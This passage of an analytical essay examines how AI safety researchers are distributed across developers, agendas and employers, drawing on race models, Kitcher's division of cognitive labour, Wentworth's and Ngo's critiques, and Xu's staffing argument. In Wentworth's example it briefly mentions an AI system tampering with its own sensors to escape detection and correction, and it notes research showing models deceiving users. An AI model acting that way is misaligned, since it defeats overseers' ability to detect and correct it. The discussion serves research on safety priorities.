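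| Three developers, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

None of these figures is an estimate. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share, then chose the value of arriving early that would make racing developers pick it. The first row is therefore an input to the scenario, and the 69 months follow from the equations once the common rule replaces the race.

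Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard for a developer to accept it, in order to compare the two forces. Under a common rule, a 0.25% reduction makes up for receiving the profits a month later. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds 7.5 percentage points to the required reduction, for a total of about 8.3%.

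The contest and developers' failure to count shared harm multiply each other, so the share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. When developers count only a third of the hazard, every private benefit of speed, including the prize, weighs three times as much against it. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers first count all the hazard from their own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the failure to count shared harm becomes the larger part. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of arriving early would make developers choose the assumed 50% share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, but they did not ask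 about a race at full speed.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the coordinated share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that such pressure may explain why companies call for regulation of their own industry, since a shared limit lets them be careful without falling behind.

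Because Gan fixes safety research at 5%, the model cannot show a developer moving people out of it, but it can show the effect of requiring more. If every developer must put 25% of its compute into safety, the racing developers raise capability research to 75% and leave no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. If safety research instead becomes more productive, developers go faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

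Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's model seem to disagree about whether faster progress on safety encourages restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because it raises the speed at which developers can go without any risk, so they have less to gain by exceeding it. Gan's model has no risk-free speed. Safety progress makes every speed less dangerous, which weakens the reason to slow down. Extra safety researchers may therefore calm a race or speed it up, depending on whether developers treat safety as a limit on speed or as one consideration among others.

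### What people did in an experimental race

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

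The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Players who had shown more appetite for risk in an earlier test were not noticeably more likely to choose it.

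Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. When a player was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048, versus 0.113 without them). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

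The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful. The unsafe option earned more in every round, and players might have chosen it often even without a prize. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of this and describe their results as associations, so "drives" is too strong a word for the title. Copying is still relevant to safety staffing because, if managers also copy their rivals, one developer's cuts could spread to developers that would not have cut first.

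### Customers, short leads and borrowed progress

Safety work can also win business, which partly offsets the lost lead. In the earlier example, this business was worth 0.8 per safety researcher. If each researcher also costs her employer 1 in lost lead, her net cost is 1.2 and the developers employ about 83 safety researchers. That is more than the 50 they employ in the pure race, but fewer than the 100 they would hire with neither effect.

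The balance is probably worse for research on catastrophic risks, which customers can hardly judge. As evidence that companies neglect this research, Trout cites a growing number of reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are evidence of haste around particular releases, but not of how many people would have worked on the tests if the company had no rivals.

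A lead must also last long enough to be worth having. In Gan's scenario, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If a head start mattered half as much, a year would multiply those odds by about 1.6, racing developers would put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. The race is therefore very sensitive to how much a head start matters, which nobody has measured directly.

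*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why a lead might last. Users supply data that improves the model, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI system has learned their habits. But in the paper's model of two developers deciding when to release a product, competition can make them release too late as well as too early. When the products rely on similar technology, one developer can wait to see whether its rival's product turns out to be dangerous. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the problem changes from releasing too early to waiting for the other to release first. At still higher risk, neither developer would release early even if they decided jointly.

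Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else. They write mainly about states, and present the view they reject as a game in which each side's payoff is 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reply that racing is far more dangerous, even for the winner, than these payoffs reflect. If the danger reduced the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, for example, each side would do best to hold back as long as the other did. Their argument applies only partly to companies, since a developer can profit from being a few months ahead without dominating the world.

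Capability research may also help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as an argument for racing, because researchers need advanced systems to study and such systems may eventually do some of the safety research themselves. If so, moving a researcher from safety to capability work is not a complete loss for safety. In Gan's equations, stronger models can make safety research more productive, but the figures above leave out this effect.

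### Researchers can refuse

All these models divide compute, effort or resources in general, and none includes a person who can turn down a job. A developer can assign its compute to any project, but researchers have to agree to the work. This affects how much of its lead a developer loses by working on safety, because employing a safety researcher who would refuse to do capability work takes nobody away from capability work.

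Suppose 70 of the qualified people feel this way, so that each costs a developer only her salary of 1, while anyone else still costs 2. Developers would hire all 70 and no one else, up from a total of 50, because the last person hired is worth about 1.4 to her employer, which is more than 1 but less than 2. This assumes developers have money to spare. If a developer's payroll is fixed, her salary could have paid for a capability researcher, so the lost lead is again part of the cost of hiring her.

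A safety researcher also needs compute, which her company can use for something else even if she objects. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to its superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company did not keep this promise, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. While the team existed, a count of safety staff would not have shown the shortage of compute.

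Employees can also put pressure on their company. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement on pacing AI development that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. Staff who are hard to replace could discourage a developer from neglecting safety by threatening to leave. Actually leaving may have the opposite effect, because a safety researcher who resigns frees her salary and compute for capability research.

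## How researchers come to crowd into the same agendas

Safety researchers can each choose an agenda sensibly and still end up badly distributed across agendas. Philosophers of science call this problem the division of cognitive labour. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether scientists could all judge the evidence correctly and still divide their efforts in a way none of them would want.

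In "The Division of Cognitive Labor", Philip Kitcher imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Just before noon, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49%. An experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all study phlogiston in the morning and switch to Lavoisier's theory once the news spreads. No chemist has misjudged the evidence, but someone in charge of them all would have kept a few on each theory while the evidence was that close.

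In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists gave up on continental drift because physical arguments seemed to show that no force could move the continents. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on it. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if they were being unreasonable.

One reply is that a scientist can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher thought this left open why she would do so. Someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false. She has a reason only if she wants scientists as a group to reach the truth and takes account of what the others are doing.

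Choosing between methods is simpler to analyse than choosing between agendas. In Kitcher's example, chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule can either take X-ray photographs or build toy models by guesswork. X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them, and they all fail because only guesswork would have succeeded.

### Ten researchers and two agendas

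Suppose ten safety researchers each choose between agendas A and B. If *n* of them work on A, they solve it with probability 0.8(1 − 0.7ⁿ). If *m* work on B, they solve it with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ᵐ). Each extra person closes 30% of the remaining gap between an agenda's chance of success and its ceiling, which is 80% for A and 40% for B. Each solved agenda is worth 1, and the people who worked on it share the credit equally.

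| People on A | People on B | Expected solutions | Expected credit, each person on A | Expected credit, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.777 | 0.078 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.888 | 0.085 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.958 | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.997 | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.010 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.067 |

If everyone picks the agenda more likely to succeed, all ten work on A and the field can expect 0.777 solutions. The field does better if each researcher seeks credit instead. The first to leave for B raises her expected credit from 0.078 to 0.120, and the second raises hers from 0.085 to 0.102. A third would drop from 0.094 to 0.088, so she stays on A. Neither of the two on B wants to go back, because her expected credit would fall from 0.102 to 0.085. The ten therefore settle with eight on A and two on B, and the field can expect 0.958 solutions.

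Kitcher found, surprisingly, that "ruthless egoists" who only wanted a prize could divide their labour better than high-minded colleagues who each followed the best method.

But the best split is 6 and 4. Each researcher's expected credit is the average for her agenda, whereas her value to the field is how much she raises the chance of solving it. The eighth person on A expects 0.094 in credit but raises the chance of solving A by only 0.020. The rest of her credit would otherwise have gone to her colleagues. On B she would raise the chance of success by 0.059, so moving would give the field almost 0.04 more solutions in expectation. But she would lose less than 0.01 in expected credit, so she has no reason to move.

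When both agendas are fairly promising, the loss is about 5%. Credit-seekers neglect long shots more. If B's ceiling is 20% instead of 40%, the best split is seven researchers on A and three on B, but credit-seekers all stay on A, because the first to leave would expect 0.06 in credit instead of 0.078. The best split would put one of the ten on B even if its ceiling were 4%, but no credit-seeker would move there until the ceiling reached about 26%.

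Kitcher worked out the best split for this kind of agenda in general. If *N* people are available, the ceilings are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help, the best number on the likelier agenda is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*.

Here *k* is about 0.357 and the formula gives 5.97. The formula is the same even though Kitcher assumed that at most one method could succeed, and here both agendas can. As the field grows, the difference in ceilings matters less. With twenty people, the best split is 11 and 9, so five of the ten newcomers should join the less promising agenda. Credit-seekers would settle at 14 and 6.

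### Paying for the second-best agenda

The example assumes that solving B adds its full value even if A is also solved. If A and B are two routes to the same result, a second success may be worth nothing, and the field should put more people on the likelier route. The best split is then 8 and 2, which gives a 0.804 chance of at least one success, just ahead of 7 and 3. Whether A is overcrowded depends on how much solving B would add once A had been solved. Two safety methods might do the same job, or one might catch failures the other misses.

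Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the priority rule suits cases where a second success adds little. The rule gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close their rivals were. Strevens saw this seemingly unfair rule as a device for dividing researchers between programmes. In this example, it draws slightly too many researchers to A. If a coin toss decides who was first whenever both groups succeed, both people on B do better to join A, and the chance of success falls to 0.777.

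Unequal credit can also improve the split. Suppose again that both solutions are worth having. If solving B brought one and a half times as much credit as solving A, credit-seekers would settle with 6 on B and 4 on A. According to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016), the computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren similarly found in 2011 that seemingly unfair ways of sharing credit can spread scientists efficiently, though in some cases no adjustment of credit is enough.

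Some agendas also produce nothing until enough people work on them. Suppose B needs at least three people and otherwise works as before. If all ten start on A, anyone who leaves alone gets nothing, so nobody leaves. But a lab head who moves to B with two colleagues raises the expected credit of all three from 0.078 to 0.088. Any one of them could then do better by returning to A, which would leave the other two with nothing, so the move lasts only if the head decides for all three. Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a science more flexible. A foundation can have the same effect by paying for a whole new team instead of waiting for individual applications.

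### Races for a big problem

Some problems attract people because everyone agrees they are important. Bergstrom and colleagues model scientists deciding whether to leave their usual work and race for one big prize. For example, three specialists in ancient languages could try to decipher newly found symbols. Alice has 10 units of ability and resources, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4, and their chances of winning are proportional to these numbers. The winner gets 20. Each entrant loses 4 by entering and also gives up other work for as long as the race lasts.

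If Alice and Bob enter, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose about 0.8 by joining them. If Alice and Carol enter instead, Carol expects to gain 0.3, and Bob would lose slightly by joining. Both pairs are equilibria, so who works on a problem can depend on who the researchers expect will work on it.

Even two entrants may be too many. If Alice enters alone, she expects to gain 11 and finish in half a unit of time. If Bob also enters, the expected time falls to a third of a unit, but the pair's combined expected gain is only 7. His entry is worthwhile for society only if finishing a sixth of a unit sooner is worth more than the 4 he spends to enter. Bob has no reason to weigh this, because he expects to gain 1 either way.

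Bergstrom and colleagues also found that publishing partial results can slow a field down. Sharing them helps if the same people work on the problem regardless. But a strong researcher might solve the easy stages and leave, when she would have stayed to the end if credit came only with the full solution. Others may decide not to start. An alignment agenda with many publishable early steps and one hard final step could lose researchers this way.

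*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) looks for rewards that would make researchers share each step as soon as they finish it. In its simplest case, two equally able researchers face two steps, and the second takes twice as long on average. Both publish the first step immediately if its reward is more than a quarter of the second's, but keep it secret until they have finished the second if it is less. Rewards proportional to difficulty would give the first step half as much as the second, which is enough to make both publish it immediately.

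When everyone in this model shares immediately, they all work on the same step at a time. This can waste a great deal of talent if different people are good at different tasks, though it does no harm if the best researchers are equally far ahead on every task. Banerjee and colleagues also consider a related problem where people choose among separate tasks. The right rewards exist there, but no known method can find them efficiently in general. Alignment is probably harder still, because researchers disagree about what the steps are and how difficult each one is.

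### Which kinds of success reproduce

An agenda can also grow because its researchers train more successors. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 labs, some cautious and some pursuing risky projects. In each round, an old lab closes and a student from one of the more successful labs founds a new one. Students do the kind of science their teachers did, so nobody in the simulation chooses between caution and risk.

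Cautious labs succeed 80% of the time and earn 1 unit of credit for each success. In one of O'Connor's settings, risky labs' success rates range from zero to 38% and average about 12%. If a risky success earns 5 units, an average risky lab earns about 0.6 units a round, less than a cautious lab's 0.8, but the best risky labs earn 1.9.

If students inherit their teacher's success rate, the best risky labs can fill the field with successful students, and fierce competition for jobs helps them because it favours the top labs. O'Connor was surprised that competition helped risky labs, since other philosophers had expected it to discourage risk. But a breakthrough is often hard to repeat. If a student's success rate is unrelated to her teacher's, the best risky lab's students earn 0.6 on average, the same as other labs' students, and cautious labs become more common.

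O'Connor offers the simulation as one way science could become more conservative, without claiming that it has. The same could happen in AI safety, where fellowships train much of the next generation. A mentor can teach a fellow to run a standard kind of experiment in a few months, but an agenda that depends on a rare insight will produce fewer new mentors, even if the insight is worth more.

### When nobody cares about credit

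Many safety researchers say they want to reduce risk, and would presumably give up some credit to do it. Suppose the ten researchers care only about the expected number of solutions, and start with eight on A and two on B. Each person on A correctly calculates that the total would rise from 0.958 to 0.997 if she alone moved to B. So all eight move, leaving nobody on A, and the total falls to 0.389.

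If they all correct the mistake in the same way, all ten go back to A, and the next correction sends them to B again. Each person estimates the effect of her own move as if the others will stay put, but the others are making the same estimate.

This is a coordination problem, like the electrician's contract. A split of 6 and 4 is the only one that nobody could improve by moving alone. To reach it, two of the eight have to move, but there are 28 possible pairs and nothing distinguishes one pair from another.

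Taking turns solves this problem. The first move adds 0.039 to the expected total and the second adds 0.013. The third person sees that her move would subtract 0.012, so she stays. The ten also end up split 6 and 4, without any plan, if they enter the field one at a time and each joins the agenda where she adds most. This works only if each person can see what the previous one chose. But a researcher who changes agenda may take a year to publish anything, and until then others may still think her new agenda is empty.

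Without turns, the eight could each decide at random whether to move. If each moves with a probability of one in four, two move on average, and the expected total is 0.991. That recovers about three fifths of the difference between the starting total of 0.958 and the best possible total of 1.010. The risk is small, because the total falls below its starting value only if five or more people move, which happens less than 3% of the time. But everyone has to agree roughly how many should move, and anyone the draw selects has to give up work she may enjoy.

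More information does not always help. If a report tells everyone on A on the same day that B has only two people, too many of them could move to B at once. A list of who intends to move would help much more, because each person could respond to the plans already listed, which is nearly as good as taking turns.

Differences between people also reduce the danger. If some of the eight are better suited to B, or think it more promising than the others do, only some will move. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models in this field, attributes many of the benefits of dividing research to such diversity. Kitcher likewise thought that stubbornness, personal loyalties and even greed could keep scientists spread out. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that a good division also depends on institutions, not only on the unplanned effect of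 individual choices.

All of this assumes that researchers know each agenda's chances. Kitcher defended the assumption as a simplification of something scientists already do, since they often have a rough sense that too many people are using some method. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised his model and Strevens's, and developed another approach. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of their project, sets out a version in which research approaches are points on a landscape, and the height of each point is the value of what that approach would reveal. Scientists don't know the landscape and have to explore it. That seems closer to AI safety, where nobody could assign a ceiling of 80% or 40% to an agenda with any confidence. People find out what they can make progress on by trying, and those who get nowhere tend to leave.

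### Wentworth on easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argued that most safety researchers work on easy problems when they should work on the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see.

He described two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't reliably check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge who is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither has been foolish, and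 a funder who stopped paying Alice would be right that she had produced nothing. But progress is much easier to measure than its effect on humanity's survival, and the people who make measurable progress stay.

The effect builds up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and that each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second give up for lack of results. After two years, 4 people remain on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one. Crowding does little to stop this. In the two-agenda example, people left A because each new arrival reduced everyone's share of the credit, but Bob has no reason to leave while he keeps getting results, even if many others are getting similar ones.

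Wentworth thought developers add to the problem. The head of an AI company who wants to win the race also needs a safety strategy, so he is likely to adopt the theory that lets him keep racing. That theory may gain money and staff for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. A newcomer, Carol, notices that if an AI system can tamper with its sensors, nobody can rely on their readings to detect the tampering or to train the system not to do it. She briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors, has no idea where to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, for example that the easier work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks arguing with the justification is useless because Carol will find another one.

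Wentworth traced this to recruitment. In his account, most newcomers came through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering students. He thinks the central problems require roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate, and he found no substitute for years of study in his own attempts to train people. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and let them form a mostly separate community, where their peers would reward progress on hard problems.

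Wentworth's selection argument is plausible, and it fits what O'Connor found about successes that are hard to repeat. But it does not show that the popular agendas are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledged that easy problems could be the right ones to work on, but he assumed that they mostly were not and referred doubters to other essays. He also admitted that he was speculating about other researchers' thinking. His account of funding and recruitment comes from his own experience of the field and includes no count of who gave up on what.

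### Replies and later arguments

The main reply is that researchers are right to prefer problems they can make progress on. About a year later, a reviewer of the essay on LessWrong wrote that much of what Wentworth called searching under the streetlight was correct prioritization. If Alice can do nothing about her problem, her work on it has no marginal value, however important the problem is. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, and cited another researcher's point that most work in many fields is poor while a few people do good work anyway.

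Tractable work also gives researchers feedback. Someone who predicts how a real model will behave can run the experiment and find out that she was wrong, while a researcher with an elegant theory of intelligence may go years without such a test. The feedback is most useful if the hard problems resemble the easy ones. If sensor tampering becomes a serious problem only in systems much more capable than today's, success with current systems could be misleading.

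A second reviewer was more favourable and found the account of flinching insightful, but disliked the assumption that good research has to aim directly at the whole problem. Experienced researchers who follow their curiosity can do excellent work too. If so, a field in which few people work directly on the central problem may be healthier than it looks.

Several mainstream agendas are also valuable in themselves. A demonstration that a current model will deceive its users may influence lawmakers more than a theoretical paper would. Experiments on the internals of trained models produce findings for theorists to explain. Methods for supervising AI systems are useful even if they would fail on far more capable systems.

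Someone can accept all this and still think the next researcher should work on theory. Arguments about the quality of mainstream work concern its average value, so Wentworth's critics would also need to show that the next person would add more there than they would on theory. Wentworth would need to show that enough suitable people exist to make progress outside the mainstream.

Two assessments from 2026 give work on existing models more credit than he did. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* observes that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but it considers this improvement too slow for the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the necessary work and argues that some older worries do not apply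 to language models, but it also doubts that researchers will finish in time. Since the first essay describes its claims as intuitions and the second offers only a guess, neither can settle whether the field has the right mix of agendas.

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers had done a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the previous decade, partly because of how they chose projects. In his account, they increasingly justified a project by its marginal effect on the future, and the future could go so many ways that anyone who wanted to do a project could find a scenario in which it helped. Ngo thinks money, prestige and the wish to do something important made people favour the convenient scenarios.

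Ngo's account of ChatGPT resembles the case of the eight researchers who all move to B. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model look things up online, and some people joined WebGPT because they hoped it would make models more honest. Ngo does not remember exactly how the team justified releasing ChatGPT, but he expects they reasoned that somebody else would release something similar if they did not. The group most likely to do so was another one that also claimed to care about alignment and was reasoning the same way. Each group treated the others' behaviour as fixed, and Ngo calls the result a "colossal coordination failure".

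He found the same pattern in arguments about overhangs, which are stocks of easy improvements that nobody has used yet. Some researchers worried that a developer might suddenly use them all, so they thought it safer to make those improvements early and leave less room for fast progress later. Each assumed that something else, such as the supply of chips or money, would still limit the pace. But other people who cared about safety were finding reasons to increase those supplies faster too.

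A researcher can avoid this mistake by asking what everyone in her position should do, instead of what she should do if the others carry on as before. For the eight people on A, the first question leads to something like the one-in-four draw, and the second leads to the stampede. The first question is harder to apply in practice because she has to decide who is in her position.

Ngo's history relies heavily on his own recollections and on private conversations. He also prefers agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, one of the agendas he and Wentworth think the field neglects. Others dispute parts of his account. Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without that method. Ngo replies that OpenAI found people preferred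 the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. The result is good evidence that the method improved the answers, but it does not show how much later a similar product would have appeared if alignment researchers had worked on something else.

Ngo believes that the field is repeating its mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to his retrospective, quotes the four he lists. One is doing alignment research that closely resembles capability research, especially building AI systems to automate alignment research. Many people could each have a good reason to join that agenda if they assume the rest of the field will stay where it is.

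## Whether too many safety researchers work at a few companies

Researchers can make the same mistake about employers as about agendas. Someone who takes a safety job at a large developer may assume that one more person there makes little difference to anyone else, and many others may assume the same. Together, their choices could put most safety researchers at a few companies and leave hardly anyone to check those companies from outside.

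### What a developer can offer

Money is the easiest difference to see. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity to stop people joining a start-up founded by one of its co-founders. Few safety researchers can expect sums like these, but less famous staff also receive equity, which universities, charities and governments cannot offer. *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (IBTimes UK) reported that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than it would cost to exercise them on 30 June 2026. Divided equally among the 5,300 people who worked there three months later, that would be about $18.5 million each,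 though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

Even Google has struggled to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on equity. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in June that people who joined either company before it went public could gain from the listing, which Google, already worth two trillion dollars, could not easily match. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its newer recruits have missed that chance.

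Researchers also go where they can do the work they want. Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he wrote about the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he thought the job suited his skills unusually well. He also wanted to see up close how companies develop AI and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025. He wrote in *Career update* that getting papers approved at DeepMind had become so much harder that he could not do the work he thought most important.

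A 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which Nolan summarised, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

These figures cover engineers in general, so they do not show where safety researchers went. They may also reflect growth as much as preference, because a company hiring quickly tends to take more people from its rivals than it loses to them. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

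### How sensible choices could add up badly

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 safety researchers work at developers. Each would lose 3 units of benefit by moving to an outside body, through lower pay, less compute and fewer good colleagues. Each move would give all 100 researchers 0.1 units each, because someone independent would then check the models. A researcher who moves alone loses 3 units and gains 0.1, so she stays. If 40 moved, all 100 would gain 4 units each, and the 40 would be 1 unit better off even after their losses. But nobody moves, because nobody has a reason to move alone.

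A researcher who counted everyone's benefit would move, since 10 is more than 3. Many safety researchers say they choose jobs this way, so selfishness may explain only part of any crowding. But they have to estimate how much good they would do in each job, and it is easy to overestimate this for the job that pays better. If many researchers make this mistake, they will crowd into the same companies even if they are altruistic.

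Evaluators are the clearest example of outside bodies that lose out when developers hire safety researchers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's own staff could have made the same estimate, but outsiders would have had less reason to trust it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Those evaluators would need to understand the most advanced models without depending on a developer for their salary,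 so the scheme becomes harder to staff as developers hire more people with that expertise.

Governments have the same difficulty, and their citizenship and clearance rules further limit whom they can hire. A professor who leaves a university for a developer may train her new colleagues, but she probably stops taking doctoral students, which adds to the shortage of supervisors.

Carlsmith took these worries seriously when he joined Anthropic. He listed groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company, unhealthy competition for status, and the risk that one organisation's failure would affect so much of the field's talent. He thought his job was better done at Anthropic than elsewhere. Beyond that, he wrote that he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration of safety researchers there.

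### Xu's argument

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic compared to Google Deepmind* (2024), the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that Google DeepMind might well build the smartest models because it had a great deal of talent and owned many computers. He concluded that safety researchers should want it to have a strong safety department. Anthropic rented its computers and could be in trouble if its supplier, perhaps Amazon, decided to compete with it and stopped renting them out.

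Xu thought Anthropic had the stronger safety culture and was therefore a more pleasant place for the average safety researcher to work. That gives each researcher a personal reason to choose Anthropic, whether or not the field needs another person there. Xu had also heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence. DeepMind had recently opened a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who had chosen Anthropic for its location now had an alternative.

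Xu acknowledged that his proposal had a drawback, since safety researchers at DeepMind would face more office politics and bureaucracy and might get less research done. This matters most if a researcher's impact comes mainly from their own work, which Xu considered possible "but not that plausible". He seems to have expected more benefit from having safety-minded people inside a company that might build the most powerful models.

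Xu thought the choice between the two companies probably mattered less than the choice between working at any developer and working outside one, such as at a government institute or a non-profit like METR. He advised people to think hard about how a job at a developer could limit their later careers. If AI caused a serious disaster short of extinction, the public might see former developer staff as "corrupted", much as some climate campaigners might distrust someone who had tried to reduce an oil company's emissions from within.

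A reply listed people whose careers had not suffered from working at a developer. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a non-profit and then to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute, and Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. Xu answered that he was worried about how people would see developer staff after a disaster, and these careers are not evidence about that. They do show that developers sometimes train people whom outside bodies later hire. A count of where researchers work today can therefore make their loss to outside bodies look more permanent than it is, although three examples are little evidence of how many researchers never leave.

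### The case for keeping strong researchers together

Several people who replied to Xu defended concentration. One suggested that returns might compound when very good safety researchers work in one place, because they learn from each other and criticise each other's work. Ten people in one team form 45 pairs, while two teams of five form only 20 in total. If most of the value comes from these exchanges, splitting the team would lose much of it. The benefit must level off, though, since nobody works closely with hundreds of colleagues. The argument is therefore stronger against scattering ten researchers across ten companies than against having two large teams instead of one.

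The same commenter guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams substantially more resources, such as compute per researcher, and thought that differences in research productivity probably mattered most. Even someone who cared mainly about influence might prefer Anthropic, because DeepMind was much larger and more bureaucratic, which made it harder to change.

Another commenter, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence the culture of Anthropic and DeepMind, thought that a few more of the right people might make Anthropic's safety culture good enough, but that DeepMind was too far gone. Having one good developer seemed much better to the commenter than having none, although they found it hard to say why. If this view is right, the next researcher adds most at the company closest to having a good enough safety culture, even if it already has more safety staff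 than its rivals.

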